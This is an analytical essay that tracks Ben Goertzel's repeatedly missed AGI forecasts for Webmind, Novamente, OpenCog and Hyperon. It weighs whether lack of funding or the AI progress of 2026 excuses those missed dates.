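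This was a much better target than "three-quarters finished", since anyone could have watched the figure and judged. But OpenCog could not yet produce any language, and its parser struggled with the short, ungrammatical phrases that people type in chat. The developers nevertheless wrote that all the ingredients existed and "just" had to be extended, tuned and integrated. They put the quotation marks around "just" themselves, rightly signaling that the remaining work was not simple.

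OpenCog's *Roadmap* for 2011–2012, last edited in March 2011, shows how the earlier plan had fared. If the first plan started in January 2009 and each phase took three half-years, as its task tables suggest, some of the main tasks had slipped as follows:

| Task | First plan | Plan of March 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use attention allocation to guide logical inference | end of 2009 | March 2012 |
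| Hold conversations about what other people know | mid-2010 | June 2012 |
| Make MOSES and PLN learn from each other | end of 2011 | December 2012 |

OpenCog did not complete Phase 1 on time, and these tasks ran from one to more than two years late. Using attention allocation to guide inference and linking MOSES with PLN bear directly on cognitive synergy, because these methods were supposed to help each other. More than three years after Goertzel said his team had the design right, OpenCog's developers were still only planning to connect them.

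The new plan ran from version 0.4, due on 15 July 2011, to version 1.0, due on 31 December 2012. For version 0.4 the developers promised a five-to-ten-minute video of a figure that learns from a human player in a world of blocks and uses rudimentary English, and they planned a live demonstration that they did not expect to be very robust. Version 0.6, due in March 2012, would play hide-and-seek, which requires some idea of what another player can see. The developers thought they could reach most of these milestones with the money they had, including a grant from the Hong Kong government. The work on vision and language, however, depended partly on a fundraising drive.

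Version 1.0 was meant to be a robust engine for AI developers and game characters, not a human-level mind. OpenCog's website had a longer schedule, with full human-level AGI in 2019–2021. The developers acknowledged that funding and their own efficiency could move those dates by years in either direction.

In July 2014, a year and a half after version 1.0 was due, Goertzel and Yu (2014) still described complex AGI architectures as partially implemented and inadequately tested in *From here to AGI*. They proposed another roadmap, which called for developing one architecture simultaneously for games, robots, genomics, conversation, theorem proving and program learning, so that it could not become too specialised for any one of them. They acknowledged "the profound difficulty of time estimation" but projected that the roadmap could be completed "in a decade or less". That puts human-level AI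 at July 2024 at the latest, three to five years after the dates on the website.

### Hyperon

In October 2023, Goertzel and colleagues described Hyperon as a rewrite of OpenCog, mostly from scratch, based on similar ideas about the mind but intended to be faster on large networks, easier to use and mathematically cleaner. It has a new AtomSpace that can be spread over many computers, and a new programming language, MeTTa, in which developers write the system's knowledge and its methods of thinking. OpenCogPrime, by then usually called CogPrime, remained the default plan for a mind, but the group was also experimenting with others.

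Rewriting OpenCog addressed real weaknesses in the old software, but it also makes earlier progress hard to measure. Goertzel's teams had already replaced the core of the Webmind engine in 1999–2000 and the engine itself from 2001. With each rewrite, the team keeps what it has learned about design but has to redo much of the tuning and testing, which Goertzel said were among the hardest parts of the work.

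Goertzel's organisation SingularityNET and its partners in the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance released the first alpha, or early test version, of Hyperon in November 2025, according to IT Brief Australia's *SingularityNET launches open-source AI platforms to decentralise development* (2025). In the alliance's announcement, Goertzel called it a place for developers and researchers to experiment. He said "there is still work to be done", but that the AtomSpace and MeTTa were now extremely fast and could run at large scale. The alliance said Hyperon was already quick at sparse, pattern-heavy tasks and that later modules would speed up denser workloads.

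These are achievements in infrastructure. The alliance announced no result on general intelligence, not even one like the conversation about Bob and the cups that OpenCog had planned for 2010. In the title of a conference paper that August, Goertzel had described Hyperon as a "practical path" to AGI. In Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI* (2026), he listed it as one of several approaches to human-level AI that researchers were still pursuing.

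## Does lack of funding or later AI progress excuse the missed dates?

When critics online brought up Goertzel's habit of expecting human-level AI within a few years, he replied in 2008 that, as far as he could recall, every forecast about his own work had assumed adequate funding. Webmind had been well funded only briefly, and Novamente and OpenCogPrime had never been. He still thought it reasonably likely that OpenCogPrime could lead to human-level AI in three to ten years, which means between 2011 and 2018 if the funding had come immediately.

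His memory was not quite right, since his 1999 and 2002 forecasts did not depend on new money. But most of his forecasts from 2006 on included that condition when he made them, so he did not invent it afterwards to explain his misses.

He also acknowledged that he had no mathematical proof that the design would work and no rigorous calculation behind the number of years. If the estimate proved wrong by a factor of five (15 to 50 years), he would consider the work about as worthwhile as before. If it was wrong by a factor of ten (30 to 100 years), he would seriously consider moving to brain scanning, quantum computing hardware or a different AGI design. A researcher deciding what to work on can accept that margin, but an investor can't, and Goertzel's forecasts often came with an appeal for money.

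### How much money was adequate?

A forecast that depends on funding is untested rather than wrong if the funding never arrives. This helps Goertzel only if outsiders can tell whether he received the funding he specified. He named several sums between 2008 and 2010. The table takes two from his 2008 reply, one from a summary of a June 2009 interview on Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, and two from his 2010 blog post *What would it take to move rapidly*.

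| When | Sum | Total | What it would buy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | $10 million a year for ten years | $100 million | A reasonably certain answer on whether the design is adequate |
| 2008 | $1.5 million a year for three years | $4.5 million | "Amazing results", with care and without much bad luck |
| 2009 | $3 million a year for ten years | $30 million | An 80% chance of a sentient AI |
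| 2010 | $5 million a year for five years, in the US | $25 million | An "AGI toddler" |
| 2010 | $2 million a year for five years, mostly abroad | $10 million | The same, slightly less efficiently |

The largest total is 22 times the smallest, though the sums are not all for the same thing. The $100 million would pay for a test of the design, which could show that it doesn't work. The 2009 figure is a forecast with a stated probability, which makes it the boldest of the five.

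The 2010 budget is the most useful for judging Goertzel because he showed how he calculated it. He wanted ten AI developers, five infrastructure programmers, five people for robots, five for virtual worlds and five support staff. With himself, Cassio Pennachin and a business manager, that made 33 people. At $130,000 each, they would cost $4.3 million a year, which he rounded up to $5 million to cover hardware and an office.

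The result would be a toddler in a robot or virtual body that could respond sensibly when someone said "Build me something surprising out of blocks." His best guess was five years, but he said it could take three, or seven to eight. He thought getting from there to a Nobel-level scientist might not take much longer.

Goertzel argues in the post that the date depends on effort. People often asked him whether fast progress would take an "AGI Manhattan Project", and he answered that 33 people would be enough. Without them, his group was moving towards the same goal "much more slowly and erratically". He estimated that about 40% of the design was finished, the same share he had given for Novamente in 2006, and explained that the company had mostly built whatever its paying projects needed. A lack of money would explain why the figure hardly changed in four years of poorly funded work, but so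 would a plan that kept growing as the team found out how hard it was.

Goertzel had talked to a fair number of people who could have funded the project. Many respected it but were not confident that it would succeed, and the AI expert at their local university was likely to tell them that human-level AI was centuries off. Goertzel concluded that only an astonishing demonstration, an "AGI Sputnik", would persuade them, and that he needed their money to build one. This was a real difficulty, but the funders also had reason to doubt him. By his own account, he had been refining the same design since about 1996, and he still had no such demonstration.

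### What happened when there was money?

Webmind comes closest to a funded test of Goertzel's forecasts. In 2010 he recalled that it had a 45-person AGI research team, twelve more people than his plan that year called for. Even if all 45 had worked from 1998 to 2001, they would have put in 135 person-years, against 165 in the 2010 plan, and the true figure must be lower because the team grew gradually. So Webmind never had quite what he later called the minimum. But the company's original schedule had allowed only one year of funded work to reach human-level conversation. The team got about three years, which met the forecast's funding condition, and still did not reach that goal.

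The 2011 OpenCog roadmap is a second case, though it concerned software rather than human-level AI. Its developers expected their existing funding to cover most of the milestones, but a year and a half after the deadline Goertzel still described such architectures as partially implemented.

In December 2017 SingularityNET, with Goertzel as chief executive, raised $36 million in less than a minute by selling digital tokens to the public. According to the press release that FinSMEs (2017) printed, the company had capped individual contributions after demand reached $361 million. In his website note *SingularityNET’s Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI*, Goertzel wrote that he had "finally gotten some significant funding behind my AGI visions".

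The sum was well above Goertzel's 2010 budget of $25 million, even after adjusting for seven years of inflation. Under that plan, a five-year project started immediately would have produced an AGI toddler by the end of 2022, but none appeared.

However, SingularityNET did not spend the money on that plan. In an interview published by Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for start-ups, a SingularityNET representative said the $36 million was paying for the first versions of the company's platform, for advanced AI and for making the humanoid robot Sophia smarter. Neither the interview nor the press release gives the share, if any, that went to OpenCog or its successor, Hyperon.

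Goertzel's later account suggests that AGI research itself did not get the largest share. In a 2026 interview, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he told Shapira that the focus at SingularityNET had "largely been on building a decentralized infrastructure for AGI". He said his team had spent the previous three years making Hyperon run at scale, and was only then moving a couple of decades of prototypes onto it.

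The token sale therefore weakens the excuse that funding was lacking, because Goertzel led the organisation that chose to spend the money on something else. It doesn't refute the 2010 plan, which nobody has carried out as written. By 2026 he was raising funds for another venture, OpenBGI, because the work needed "a lot more compute". If he alone decides what counts as adequate resources, it is hard to see what result could count against the design.

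### Would more money have helped?

In March 2009 Ben Goertzel, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel put this question to 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for AGI researchers. According to *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), eleven were academics, including six doctoral students, and most of the others led or did research at companies and independent organisations. All but four were actively doing AI research.

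Respondents to the survey estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third grader, doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond human level. For each milestone, they gave a best guess and the dates by which they were 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% confident that AI would reach it. They then answered again assuming AGI research received $100 billion a year.

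According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, warns that people at such a conference are probably selected for optimism. Even so, Goertzel's dates of 2016 to 2020 were at the early end of the respondents' expectations. Opinions varied widely. A blog post that borrowed the article's title, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), gives figures its writer read from the article's missing chart. It reports that 42% expected AI to pass the test within ten to twenty years, and 38% expected it to match a third-grader's abilities in that time. With 21 people surveyed, those figures differ by only one respondent.

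Respondents changed their forecasts by only a few years when they imagined the extra money, though a typing error led some to consider $1 billion instead of $100 billion. Several thought that massive funding would slow the field down, because scholars would turn to making money and to administration. Many thought that AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few capable people. Goertzel and his co-authors judged these doubts sincere, since the respondents themselves stood to gain from the money. The published version, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), added that the experts were most sceptical of funding concentrated in a few approaches.

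This is awkward for Goertzel but doesn't contradict him outright. He was asking for a few million dollars a year, and several respondents wanted modest sums for many different groups, which could have included his. But they doubted that lack of money was the main obstacle. Goertzel had said something similar in 2007, when he told Nason that most earlier AGI projects had failed for conceptual reasons. By that standard, flaws in his own designs are the first explanation to consider for their disappointing results.

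In 2008, Yudkowsky objected to AI designs that consist of boxes labeled with the names of mental abilities. A person understands the label "creativity" because the person has a mind, but the label is meaningless to a computer. He held that the hard part of building AGI was scientific understanding, and that people trying to build it mistook the problem for one of applying techniques. His objection to this general style of design is not entirely fair to Novamente, whose reasoning and program-learning methods were real algorithms. It applies more strongly to the claim that those algorithms would produce a mind.

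Goertzel replied that his estimate might be mistaken but was not naive, since he had discussed the issues with many knowledgeable people. In 2010 he explained his reasoning more fully, arguing that the whole system should reach human level if all its parts worked roughly as expected, and that all the parts were very likely to work. The first claim is the hypothesis of cognitive synergy, which his teams had not yet tested on anything like a complete system. The second claim does not follow from each part being likely to work. If a design has ten parts, each with an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all ten work is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

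Futurismic's April 2007 blog post *The AI Manhattan Project* raised a simpler objection, that Goertzel, as head of Novamente, probably had a vested interest in claiming that a crash programme could produce AGI in under a decade. He later wrote that he had examined himself at length for wishful thinking and did not believe he was deluded. Introspection is a poor check on wishful thinking compared with seeing whether dated forecasts come true.

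### His forecasts since 2024

In recent years Goertzel has mostly forecast when anyone will build human-level AI, and has dropped the funding condition.

| When | Forecast | Due date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2024 | Three to eight years, most likely 2029 or 2030 | 2027–2032 |
| Late 2024 | Three to five years | late 2027 to late 2029 |
| 2026 | A breakthrough during 2026 is "possible, not probable" | end of 2026 |
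| 2026 | 2029, though perhaps as early as 2027 or as late as 2032 | 2027–2032 |

The first comes from his closing remarks at a conference in Panama, which Live Science reported in *AI singularity may come in 2027*. He gave TechRadar the second, and Electronic Specifier published the third. The last is from the interview with Shapira. In Koetsier's *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, he also defined AGI as machines with the general intelligence of "a really smart human on their best day".

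These forecasts have been more stable than the old ones, as the predicted window did not move in the two years between the first row and the last. In 2024 Goertzel also gave his reasons, citing the extrapolations of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted human-level AI for 2029 in a 2005 book, the rapid improvement of large language models, and his own work on Hyperon. Goertzel acknowledged that he could be wrong and that AGI might need a quantum computer with a million qubits.

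Goertzel told Shapira that he had agreed with Kurzweil about 2029 from the start. This is hard to reconcile with a countdown to 2016, unless 2029 was his forecast for business as usual and the earlier dates assumed a greater effort. If so, the unconditional forecast was more useful, but he gave it much less prominence. In 2010 he even complained that Kurzweil's date would lead investors to put off worrying about AGI until about 2025. He now says Kurzweil's curves already accounted for people's willingness to pay for a new technology, which a forecast that begins "if we are funded" leaves out.

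### Does AI in 2026 vindicate him?

By late 2026, AI was doing things that most people in 2006 would have expected much later. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes ten days in November when AI systems helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 problem about prime numbers, and proofs separating major classes in algebraic complexity theory. People still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

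Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said in September that "AGI has arrived", after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". The AGI Society pointed out that neither had given a definition or a test. The results it collected were very strong but uneven, with 97.6% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark and 41.4% on AutomationBench. In a *Scientific American* article from the same month, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser observed that the meaning of the term had shifted. If Huang and Brockman are right, Goertzel's latest forecast put AGI slightly too late.

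Some of his older claims have held up well. He said in 2006 that computer science could reach powerful AGI well before anyone emulated a brain, and language models are not built like brains. He also thought human-level AI was much nearer than most academics did. In a poll at a 2006 conference, which Goertzel and colleagues cite, 41% of a group of AI researchers thought computers would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought it would take more than 50 years. Recent forecasts have also usually been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters (people with the best records in geopolitical forecasting) and the general public had expected much slower progress, while the heads of AI companies had been a little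 too optimistic. But someone who expects human-level AI soon in every decade will be right in one of them, and Todd's finding about 2025 and 2026 does not excuse a forecast of 2011 or 2016.

The effect of money is harder to judge. When Shapira suggested that Goertzel had been a decade early, Goertzel answered that his talk had promised human-level AGI in ten years "if we really, really try", and that humanity had not tried until ChatGPT shocked the people who control the resources. Trillion-dollar companies were now trying, he said, and progress was fast. He has a point, and the AGI-09 respondents who expected little from massive funding look mistaken.

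This defence undercuts the earlier one. In 2008 Goertzel said that his design did not need funding on the scale of a Manhattan Project, and in 2010 he said that the computers of the day were sufficient. But in 2026 he told Shapira that researchers probably need machines on a large scale even to run the experiments that would improve the basic learning algorithms. If that is also true of his own approach, $5 million a year was never enough, and OpenCog would have missed its dates even with full funding.

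The money did not go into designs like his either. The systems that impressed the world grew out of large neural networks trained on vast amounts of text. Goertzel replies that these products combine more methods than they appear to, since companies surround the network with ordinary software, external memory and, in mathematics, a program that checks proofs. This description is fair, and it gives some support to his old view that several methods work better together than one. But the systems of 2026 are still far from the cognitive synergy he planned for OpenCog, because most of their general ability comes from the network.

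Goertzel thinks language models will be a component of AGI, a kind of "knowledge oracle" that serves a central cognitive process. He told Shapira that on their own they lack grounding in reality, lasting memory and creativity, and that they stop learning when their training ends. The evidence since then is mixed. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Memory clearly mattered, as he said, but a fairly simple addition supplied it. The mathematics of November is also hard to reconcile with his remark that such models recombine their training material "in a shallow way".

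Goertzel's own recent work also uses a language model. OmegaCLAW, a prototype from SingularityNET, combines one with a symbolic memory based on the AtomSpace, so that it remembers its users and what it did before. Goertzel called it the first case in his AGI career in which "more capability by far popped out" than he thought he had put in, though he conceded that this was a subjective impression that benchmarks might not show. He had expected that kind of emergence from Webmind, Novamente and OpenCog, but by his own account he first saw it when he built on a language model. He still told Shapira that he expects to reach AGI before the big companies do.
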